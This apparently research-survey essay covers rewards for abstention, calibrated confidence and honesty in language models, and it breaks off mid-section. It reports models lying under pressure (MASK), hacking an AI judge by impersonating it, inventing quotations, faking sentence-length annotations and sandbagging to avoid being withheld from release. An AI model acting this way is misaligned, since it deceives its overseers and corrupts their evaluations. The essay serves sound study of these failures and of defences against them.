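Answer keys for short questions also go wrong when they omit acceptable forms of an answer. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, graded a model's answers by whether they exactly matched a listed name or alias. They then reviewed 150 responses from two question sets. They judged 40 of the 62 responses marked wrong to be correct, and confirmed all 64 marked correct.

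The two-thirds figure can't be extended to all apparent errors, because Terven and colleagues chose the sample to include different kinds of cases, not to represent the whole test. Also, only one person reviewed the labels, which ChatGPT had proposed. But every labeling error they found was a correct answer marked wrong. A key with missing aliases makes answering look riskier than it is, so a policy trained on it may learn to say "I don't know" when it could have answered correctly. The errors affected comparisons between methods much less. Correcting the reviewed labels barely changed the advantage of the study's best method over its baseline on TriviaQA, presumably because both methods had lost credit for the same kinds of answers.

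Some questions have no settled answer. Suppose the archive gives 1934 for the bridge and a plaque on it gives 1935. A policy can state either year with complete confidence and earn full credit under the support rule, but under the contradiction rule it loses credit whichever year it states, unless the search finds only one of the sources. *From Verdict to Process* (2026) trains a fact-checking agent on AVeriTeC, a collection of claims that has a fourth label, "Conflicting Evidence", for such cases. With that label, a scorer could give full credit to an answer that reports both dates and less to one that states either as certain.

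## Rewarding admissions of ignorance and stated confidence

Missing knowledge is a more common problem than conflicting sources. When the policy lacks the relevant knowledge, the best it can do is say so, or give an answer along with how likely that answer is to be right. Whether it learns to do either depends on how the reward for "I don't know" compares with the reward for a mistake.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring teaches guessing

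Most outcome rewards give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Suppose someone asks when the small-town bridge opened, and the policy only vaguely favours the 1930s. If it picks a year from that decade, it has perhaps a 10% chance of being right, so guessing has an expected reward of 0.1, compared with 0 for abstaining. Guessing would still have the higher expected reward if the chance of being right were one in a thousand.

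GRPO passes this incentive on to the policy. If eight attempts at a question produce one right guess at the year, three wrong guesses and four abstentions, the right guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven replies get −0.38 each. Training therefore penalizes each honest abstention as much as each wrong guess.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best reply under such scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer, because some answer always has a chance above zero of being correct. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines score this way. Developers compare models by these benchmarks, so the incentive to guess can persist even if no training reward includes it. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters wrong. Its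 accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that models learn to state falsehoods before any reward is involved, while they learn to predict text. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can also classify them, by calling a statement valid if its probability is high enough. Its rate of false output therefore has a lower bound:

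$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is how often the model misclassifies statements from an equal mix of valid ones and random errors, $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. Nothing distinguishes an obscure person's birthday from the other 364 dates, so the model often misclassifies statements about such birthdays. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

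This bound applies to the model before further training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the paper, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

### Making errors cost something

The remedy is an old one from school exams. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and an error $-L$. A policy with probability $p$ of being right gains by answering if

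$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make answering pay only above a chosen threshold $t$, the designer sets $L/(1+L) = t$, which gives

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For $t = 0.75$, the penalty for an error is $0.75/0.25 = 3$. The expected score from answering is then $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ for a policy that is 80% likely to be right, and $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$ for one that is 70% likely to be right. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.) Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 need penalties of 1 and 9.

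The designer could instead give 1 for a correct answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for an error. In general, the threshold is the gap between the rewards for abstaining and for an error, divided by the gap between the rewards for a correct answer and for an error. This formula helps in comparing studies, which use different reward scales.

No single confidence threshold suits every use, because a made-up load limit for a lift does more harm than a made-up meaning for an acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore want each question to include its threshold, so that the same model can be cautious when errors would do serious harm and guess when they would do none. An evaluator can then test whether the model adjusts to the threshold.

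### Error and abstention rates on SimpleQA

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four leading models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They also tried a consistency check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. The rates below were calculated by subtraction from their rounded scores, so they may be off by a point or two.

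| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check | Abstained, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check reduced GPT-5's error rate by 30 points and its rate of correct answers by 7 points. Most users would probably accept that trade, but it would lower GPT-5's score on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy.

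Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on a third of the questions, so developers can evidently build a model that abstains even though accuracy scores reward guessing. But it was only partly good at choosing when to abstain. It was wrong on about 45% of the questions it answered, nearly the same share as GPT-5. When it was instructed to always guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, which suggests it could have correctly answered roughly a quarter of the questions it had declined.

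Stating a penalty of 1 in the question raised all four models' scores under that penalty. Grok 4 improved most, from 0.02 to 0.22. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and didn't intend a controlled comparison of the models. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

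### Tuning the reward for "I don't know"

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models with GRPO on medical exam questions that had four options plus "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1 and an error −1, and the researchers varied the reward for abstaining. The table's second column gives the threshold each reward implies.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
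|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78% | 55.7 / 27 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48 / 10.3 / 41% |

A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at −0.5 abstaining never beats guessing, and neither model abstained. At 0.3, Qwen got 10.3% of the questions wrong, down from 32.5% before training, when it could not abstain. But its correct answers also fell from 67.5% to 48%, so it lost nearly one correct answer for each error it avoided.

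Granite collapsed into abstaining on every question. When abstaining earned 0, it answered 21% of the questions and got 71% of those right. That is above the 65% threshold, so the same behaviour would have earned slightly more than total abstention, though the difference could be chance because the test set had only about 100 questions. The collapse is hard to reverse because a group of eight abstentions gives GRPO no learning signal.

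On mathematics problems with free-form answers, by contrast, Granite abstained too rarely for training to reinforce abstention. It abstained on only 0.03% of them before training, so with eight attempts per problem, about one group of attempts in 400 would include an abstention. After training it never abstained, though its accuracy rose from 46% to 66%.

Jha and colleagues then taught abstention first, by having the model imitate answers of which a random 30% said "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version was right on 35% of the problems, wrong on 26% and abstained on 39%. They present this as halving the untrained model's errors, but compared with the version that never abstained, its error rate was only 8 points lower and its share of correct answers was 31 points lower. Replacing only the answers the model had got wrong led to even worse results, with 21.3% right and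 33.7% wrong. Jha and colleagues blame the larger share of "I don't know" among the answers it imitated, about 60%.

TruthRL (2025) also gives three fixed rewards, but it uses a model to judge which answers are correct. Terven and colleagues describe the method but warn that its results can't be compared directly with their own because the data and training settings differ.

### Training the policy or adding a selector

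Terven and colleagues compared two ways of getting Qwen3-14B to abstain. The first trained the model with reinforcement learning on 504 trivia questions. For a stated threshold $t$, the reward was $1-t$ for a correct answer, $-t$ for an error and 0 for abstaining, which is a scaled-down version of the rule above. The second left the model unchanged and used a separate scorer to decide which of its answers to show.

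The filter, the scorer that needs the least compute, uses the probability that the original model assigns to "True" when prompted to say whether its answer is true. Terven and colleagues adjusted these probabilities to match the model's actual accuracy on 500 further questions. They also trained a selector, a modified copy of the model, on 8,000 of the model's answers marked right or wrong. The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used to train the policy.

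| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Answers wrong | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Answers wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best of four trained policies | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
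| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

Reinforcement learning made the policy much more cautious, but the filter did about as well without that training. The selector was clearly better than the filter on TriviaQA, answering more questions with fewer errors.

The stated threshold had little effect on how often the trained policies answered. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by only about two percentage points, and the reduction was just as large for a policy whose reward ignored the threshold. One likely reason is that the threshold changes the training signal only when some attempts in a group abstain. At a threshold of 0.75, a correct answer earns 0.25 and an error earns −0.75. At 0.9, they earn 0.1 and −0.9. The gap is 1 in both cases, so if all eight attempts answer, subtracting the group's mean leaves the same advantages as right-or-wrong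 scoring.

An earlier experiment by Terven and colleagues supports penalizing errors. They trained three models with a reward that penalizes errors and with right-or-wrong rewards, then tested them on both question sets. The penalty reward led to higher scores in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 per question, but five of its six scores were still below zero. Penalties help, but a policy that abstains more isn't necessarily good at choosing when to abstain.

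Confidence calibrated on the training questions can also be too high on other questions. At a threshold of 0.65, no more than about 35% of the answers shown should be wrong. With the filter, 23% were wrong on TriviaQA, where Terven and colleagues had calibrated it, but 63.2% were wrong on NQ-Open. The selector did better, but 45.7% of the NQ-Open answers it showed were still wrong. It scored a right NQ-Open answer above a wrong one 79% of the time, so it could still tell better answers from worse ones, but its probabilities were too high. Recalibrating on a few hundred checked answers from each new kind of question might fix much of this.

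### How a model settles on answering

A separate scorer may help because models don't fully use the information they have. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters just before they wrote their first word. Some of the questions had no definite answer or came with a text that didn't contain the answer. For each question, they compared the model's highest score for any token that could begin an ordinary answer with its highest score for any token that could begin an abstention, such as "Insufficient". The higher score matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

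On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one model to 41% for another. Even so, in a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the difference was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small share of each model's internal components, typically about 5%. The components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining mostly act late and are often too weak to reverse the lean towards answering that has built up by then. Moderately amplifying the late components reduced mistaken answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised mistaken abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. A reward that simply makes abstention more likely could have the same effect.

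Reading the components separately worked much better. A small network trained on their activity decided correctly 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points above the models' own inclination, and cut mistaken abstentions to 12.7%. On two benchmarks it hadn't trained on, the gain was 6.9 points. These experiments cover only questions that nobody could answer from the information given. The question about the bridge's opening year has an answer, which the model may just have learned badly, so the same signals might be weaker there.

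### Paying for accurate confidence

A policy can also answer every question and state its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a measure of error first used for weather forecasts. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected Brier score is

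$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Only $(q-p)^2$ depends on the report, and it is smallest when $q = p$. The best report is therefore the true probability.

With that report, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so the policy also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose it has found a clue about the bridge, and 1934 now has a 40% chance of being correct. Reporting 0.4 earns 0.16 on average, while claiming certainty earns −0.2.

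Other scoring rules with the same property can go wrong when combined with a reward for correctness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns against the logarithmic score, which has no limit on its penalty. With natural logarithms, the honest answer about the bridge would earn −0.27 on average. The policy could earn 0 instead by naming a year it knows is false and stating a confidence of 0. A deliberately wrong answer earns more than an honest one whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

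The *Guide* credits the Brier score's fixed range with preventing deliberate errors from being rewarded, but the penalty's weight matters too. If a designer doubles the Brier penalty, the expected reward for an honest report becomes $p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct. This is negative when $p$ is below 50%, so a model can again earn more reward by making deliberate errors.

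Damani and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while their reward improved it and kept accuracy high, both on the kind of questions used in training and on others. Their reward also did better than separate classifiers trained to estimate confidence afterwards. This seems to conflict with the October result, where the separate selector did best, but Terven and colleagues trained their policies on very little data and for a different task. Because the reward compares the policy's stated confidence with its own success, it also avoids the false certainty a student can copy from a teacher that sees the solution.

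### Hedges that commit to nothing

The Brier score penalises a policy that states the same confidence for every answer, even if that confidence is right on average. If half the answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half 30%, reporting 60% each time gives an average penalty of 0.24, while reporting 90% and 30% gives 0.15.

The scoring rule doesn't penalise vague answers. "The bridge opened in the twentieth century" might have a 99% chance of being true and would earn about 0.98, compared with 0.16 for "1934". A policy that answered this way would be honest and accurate but of little use to someone who needed the year. For short questions, an answer key prevents this because only a year counts as correct. For longer answers, the designer has to decide how precise a claim must be to earn credit.

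Hedged wording causes a similar problem for rewards with three outcomes. A grader could count "Possibly 1934, though I'm not certain" as a correct answer or as an abstention. If it counts the reply as correct when the year is right and as an abstention when the year is wrong, there is again no penalty for guessing. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories leave out hedges, omitted details and requests for clarification. A designer who uses these categories could count any reply that names a year as an answer.

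### Confidence within a long answer

Abstaining from the whole answer is crude when it would contain thirty claims, because the policy may be able to get twenty of them right. *Only Say What You Know* trains a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then write an answer from the reliable steps.

VeriScore labels a reasoning step as reliable if it finds support for enough of the step's claims. GPT-5 then revises the model's original answer, removing or softening whatever came from unreliable steps. The model learns to imitate both the labelled reasoning and the revised answer. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the revision raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the revised answers added nothing new.

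The table gives averages over five benchmarks of the score that combines precision with completeness.

| Model | Before training | Trained to abstain | Binary RAR | Reliability labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 37.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

A second round of training with a stronger teacher raised the 4B model's score to 66.1 and the 8B model's to 70.6. The largest gains were on biographies, where Qwen3-8B improved from 39.9 to 49.7 with the labels alone.

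Abstention scores low partly because of the measure. An answer with no supported claims scores 0, so "I don't know" gets the same score as a page of made-up claims, as it would under right-or-wrong scoring. The comparison with Binary RAR is fairer because both methods still produce long answers, although VeriScore was used here for both the training labels and the test. The labels also share the support rule's bias against true facts that the web doesn't record.

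### Who knows which answers were right

All of these training methods depend on information about whether the answer to each training question was right, or at least whether the question could be answered. Jha and colleagues used the exam's answers, Terven and colleagues used lists of accepted names, and *Only Say What You Know* used search results. Even the network that takes a model's internal components as input was trained on questions that people had marked as answerable or not.

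Mistakes in these labels affect what the policy learns about itself. Suppose the key wrongly rejects a share $e$ of correct answers. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns credit with probability $p(1-e)$, so answering pays only if

$$p > \frac{t}{1-e}$$

With $t = 0.75$ and a key that rejects 10% of correct answers, the real threshold for answering rises to 83%. If the key rejects 25%, the threshold reaches 100%, and answering never scores better than admitting ignorance. Under the Brier reward, a policy that is always right would learn to report 90% confidence in the first case and 75% in the second. If the key instead contains a popular misconception, the policy gets the highest reward by stating it with full confidence.

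The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues used is an exception. It can run on questions that have no answer key, because the model only has to compare two of its own answers. But it catches an error only when those answers disagree.

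## Testing whether honesty carries over to questions nobody can check

For questions without an answer key, a designer has to hope that honesty learned elsewhere carries over. The argument that it will goes like this:

1. On questions with a key, the policy earns the most reward by giving true answers.
2. Its best guide to the truth is what it already represents as true.
3. So training teaches it to report what it represents as true.
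4. It keeps doing this where no key exists, because nothing in the habit depends on the key.

True answers earn the most reward, except where the answer key has mistakes such as missing aliases. What a model represents as true is also a decent guide to the truth on subjects its training text covered well. But it is unclear whether training teaches the model to report what it represents, because reward makes successful behaviour more likely and several different habits can produce the same successful answers. Even a policy that did learn to report what it represents might learn to do so only on questions that look like the ones in training.

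### A policy that predicts the checker

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the AI can predict the video correctly only by taking the picture into account, so it must represent the theft somewhere inside it. The designer wants it to report the theft when asked. People can't label such cases reliably, so the designer trains the AI on simple break-ins, where anyone watching can tell what happened, and hopes it will be honest about the rest.

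Training could produce a "direct translator", which puts what the AI represents into human terms, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. On the simple break-ins, both give the same answers and earn the same reward. When the thief uses the picture, the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

The same thing can happen with the small-town bridge. Suppose the town archive is the answer key. A clerk misspelled the designer's name in it, and it has no record of the two workers who died during construction. The model has learned the correct name and the deaths from other sources.

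| Question | What the model represents | What the archive records | Policy that reports what it represents | Policy that predicts the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did it open? | 1934 | 1934 | "1934", reward 1 | "1934", reward 1 |
| Who designed it? | Hale | Hall | "Hale", reward 0 | "Hall", reward 1 |
| How many workers died? | Two | Nothing | "Two", no score | "None", no score |

A policy that answers truthfully and one that predicts the archive's answers differ only where the key is wrong or has no answer. Training can't correct the second policy where the key has no answer, and it favors that policy where the key is wrong. If the key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions, a policy that always gives the true answer scores 980 points, while one that predicts the archive perfectly scores 1,000.

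Perfect prediction is unlikely, because nobody can guess clerical errors in advance. A policy could only memorise them, which wouldn't affect its answers to new questions. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because the policy can learn the pattern and apply it to new questions. For example, it can learn that a checker always trusts the official account.

Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training method could fail, so they don't claim that models will learn to predict the checker. They also find it plausible that a model trained on easy questions would answer harder ones honestly. Their objection shows that a designer can't tell from a high training reward which of these policies the model has learned.

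### Making the honest policy easier to learn

One reply is that honesty is simpler, because a policy that predicts the archive needs a model of what archivists record and overlook, whereas an honest policy only has to put into words what it already represents. A designer could favour honesty further by penalising complexity. Christiano and colleagues object that a model of the checker has a fixed size, while the AI's picture of the world gets harder to put into words as it grows larger and less like ours, so beyond some point predicting the checker is simpler.

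They see more promise in penalising computation, because an honest policy can reuse conclusions the model has already reached. They also consider penalising inconsistency. If two thefts are nearly identical but only one is visible on camera, a policy that reports only the visible one looks suspicious. They argue that a dishonest policy might learn to keep its answers consistent, but they call this argument far from conclusive.

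For facts about bridges, the model's concepts are probably close to ours, which favours honesty. But a language model starts out by learning to predict what people write, so it may already have a good model of the checker, and using it adds almost no complexity. The simplicity argument is therefore weakest for language models.

A designer can also vary the checkers. Suppose the archive, a newspaper and an engineer's survey each score a third of the attempts, and the policy can't predict which will score the next one. If only the archive has "Hall", that answer gets an average reward of 1/3, while the true answer, "Hale", gets 2/3. If each source is independently wrong on 10% of questions, two or more are wrong on only 2.8%. Varying the checkers takes little effort and is effective against isolated errors. It doesn't help when all three sources repeat the same mistake, or when none of them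 mentions the deaths.

The Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the vault example, offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Some suggested training on a series of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that the policy would extrapolate to the truth. The Center replied in *ELK prize results* that the policy may instead learn to predict the judgements of an evaluator slightly more careful than any in the series, and a clever enough deception could still fool that evaluator. Selecting models that agree with one another has a similar weakness, since models that all predict the evaluator's judgements will also agree.

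The remaining reply is to use a weak key on purpose. The designer could tell the policy that a clerk with half the archive will check its answers, but calculate the reward from the whole archive. A policy that predicts the clerk's answers then loses points on questions that depend on the missing half. Christiano and colleagues discuss a version in which a person tampers with the vault to fool an observer and then supplies the correct labels. This penalizes a policy that predicts what the observer would say, but not one that predicts what the person who wrote the labels would say.

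Another version names the evaluator who scored each answer and includes weak evaluators, so the policy has to copy their mistakes when it sees their names. The designer can then ask for the answer a perfect evaluator would accept. But no perfect evaluator scored the training data, and the Alignment Research Center expects the policy to behave badly when the request describes an evaluator who could never have produced that data. Weak keys push the policy towards the best key available, but not beyond it.

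### Telling lies from sincere errors

A correctness reward gives a lie and a sincere error the same score. A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia earns 0 whether it represents that as true or represents Canberra as the capital and says Sydney to please the user. Training pushes both models equally towards answering "Canberra", although only the first needs to learn the fact.

To separate honesty from accuracy, a study has to establish what the model believes and compare that with what it says. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,500 human-written examples, each about a fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some purpose, such as writing a press release. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the fact is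 yes-or-no. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief. If they are consistent, an answer under pressure that contradicts them counts as a lie, whether or not the belief is true.

A judge converts each answer into a value, such as "11.4%", and a program compares the values. On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the final verdict matched theirs 86.4% of the time.

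The models, all from early 2025 or before, lied often, at rates in the main results from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. The rest were evasions or cases with no clear belief, which don't count as lies, so a model can improve its honesty score by evading the question. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the compute used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). This is decent evidence that knowing more doesn't by itself make a model honest. It doesn't directly test whether honesty carries over, because Ren and colleagues compared finished models that differed in many ways besides their rewards.

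The benchmark infers what a model believes from its answers to neutral questions, so it can't detect a model that gives the same false answer with and without pressure. A policy that predicts the checker would give the archive's answer, "Hall", in both cases and would count as honest. The benchmark also covers only false statements, so it doesn't count omissions.

### Rewarding a separate confession

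Another approach is to reward the answer separately and then ask the model what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) introduced this as an early proof of concept, in which a model learns to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. After answering, the model writes a "confession" that lists what a good answer should have achieved, whether its own answer did so, and anything it was unsure about. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and this doesn't affect the answer's reward, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it gained by cheating and can get more by admitting it.

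The judge of the confession can also make mistakes, so a model might learn to fool it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty is usually the easier way to get the reward. Suppose a false denial fools the judge 50% of the time. An honest admission then gets more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than 50% of the time, which is likely if the model can point to the line where it cheated.

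They tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The task was to write text whose sentences had prescribed lengths, such as 12 and 18 words in turn. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words, and the judge got worse at detecting failures. The same judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In one confession, the model wrote that it had annotated the counts without meeting them.

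A later comparison tested kinds of misbehaviour that weren't in the training data. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because the model rarely accused itself falsely even before training. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the instruction it had failed to follow and explain why. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in which a high score would have stopped the model's release. In that test, the trained model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't give the reason.

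The judge needs no ground-truth labels, so confessions could in principle cover questions without an answer key. However, confessions about factual honesty are hard to verify. The judge can check a confession about a sentence's length by counting the words, but if a model states that a bridge certainly opened in 1934 and then confesses that it guessed, nothing in the text confirms that it did. A false "I was sure of the date" might convince the judge just as often, and honesty would then earn no more reward than lying.

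Barak and colleagues also found that models were more likely to fail to confess when they were confused than when they had misbehaved on purpose. This is expected, because a model cannot report an error it does not know it made. Confessions are therefore aimed at lies and shortcuts, and improving accuracy requires other methods. Confessions also cover only the questions someone thought to ask. A second model looking for signs of outside influence, such as a hint, often did worse when it read the confession than when it read the chain of thought.

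### Debate in front of a weaker judge

Without an answer key, a designer can use a judge, but the policy may learn to fool it. Debate is meant to prevent this by having a second player attack the answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested the idea at Google DeepMind on AIME-style competition problems. They withheld the correct answers from the judge and used them only to measure accuracy.

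One player, Alice, solves the problem. The other, Bob, sees her solution and writes a critique. The same policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, plays both roles with different prompts. The judge is the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which doesn't change during training. It reads the exchange and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes favour her, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

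Without Bob, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of Alice's answers included comments that impersonated the judge. The judge's own analysis shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the work, that a single policy learned to hack the judge in every setup they tried.

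With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and accuracy reached a plateau instead of falling. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with it and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The plateau matters more than this small gain, because without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Some of that stability may come from slower learning, though, since the debaters trained at a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch taught Alice to solve problems.

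Bob hacked the judge too. With no word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length, and accuracy fell sharply. Kenton and colleagues had to limit his visible critique to 150 words, though he could reason privately at any length. Even then, he used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge find a "catastrophic" flaw. With a judge that couldn't reason before it voted, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. A rebuttal from Alice helped with that judge but made no difference with the normal one.

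A short limit may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error. There is some evidence that he knew more than he conveyed. When the researchers trained him on the true answers, he learned to recognise wrong solutions but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict. They also tried having Alice write her solution in numbered steps, without a critic. Accuracy peaked lower and fell quickly, so dividing a solution into steps doesn't protect a judge that has nothing to compare them with.

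Nobody has shown that debate works for open factual questions, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. A judge can check a disputed line of algebra by working through it. But if Alice writes that the Hanseatic League lost its privileges in London in 1598 and Bob objects that it was 1589, the judge can't settle the matter by reading their arguments. It needs documents, and the documents have gaps. Christiano and colleagues also argued that even a perfect debate wouldn't rule out a policy that predicts what the judge will conclude.

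### Using agreement in place of a key

The verifier that Wu and Raghunathan trained with reference solutions and then ran without them is another substitute for a key, but it needs references to start with. Peer prediction doesn't. Economists developed it to get honest answers from people when nobody can check them, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer $A_t$ is before and after reading another's answer $A_s$. The second model earns

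$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

Suppose the expert gives "1934" a probability of 0.2 before reading the other model's answer. If the answer raises the probability to 0.5, its score is ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. If the answer is misleading and lowers the probability to 0.1, its score is ln(0.1/0.2), or about −0.69. An uninformative answer leaves the probability at 0.2, so its score is 0.

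Qiu and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier fine-tuning had made deceptive and trained it to prefer answers with high scores. This restored most of its truthfulness, even when the expert was a model with only 0.135 billion parameters. An ordinary judge did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. If all the models start from the same expectations, honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by lying while the others are honest. If their expectations differ, honest answering is still approximately an equilibrium when the pool of models is large and varied.

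Peer prediction rewards a model for reporting what it represents, which is what honesty requires, but it also gives full credit for a shared mistake. If every model has learned from the same websites that a bridge opened in 1937, then "1937" predicts the others' answers very well, even if the date is wrong. The method also guarantees that honesty earns the most reward only when the other models are honest, and it doesn't ensure that training will make them so.

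Logical consistency can serve a similar purpose. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) labels answers as true or false without an answer key, subject to rules such as "two different answers to the same question can't both be true." It tests the labels on TruthfulQA and on solutions to GSM8K problems. Consistency alone can't identify the truth, because labels that track something else, such as what most people would say, can also be perfectly consistent.

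### From easy questions to hard ones

Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones gives the most direct evidence of whether honesty carries over. By 2024, researchers were studying this as easy-to-hard generalisation, and early work found that training on easy tasks improved accuracy on harder ones in many subjects.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, suspected that the test data had been too favorable. Under conditions closer to those a designer would face, they tested easy-to-hard training and several methods that use no labels. For easy-to-hard training, they trained a small classifier on a model's internal activity to tell true from false in simple comparisons of size, then used it to judge harder statements.

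Something other than truth may stand out more to the model. Each statement in a set of political statements had a label for accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. Most methods picked up the leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. In mathematics, a note that some character agreed with a solution could mislead the methods, which is similar to the worry about predicting the checker.

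Another difficulty is that nobody knows how many unlabelled examples are true, so the training set may contain almost no false ones. The third difficulty is that some questions have no definite answer. The study mixed mathematics with political value judgments, and a good method should give the value judgments middling scores rather than call them true or false. No method did reliably well on any of the three difficulties, and combining methods helped only partly.

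These experiments used Llama 3.1 models that judged statements without reasoning first, so newer models trained by reinforcement learning may do better. The results still show that good transfer from easy to hard questions on clean benchmarks is weak evidence of good transfer when truth competes with another signal, so a test has to include that competition deliberately.

### A test a designer can run

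Nobody can score answers to questions that truly have no key. A designer can instead take a subject that has one and treat it as if it didn't:

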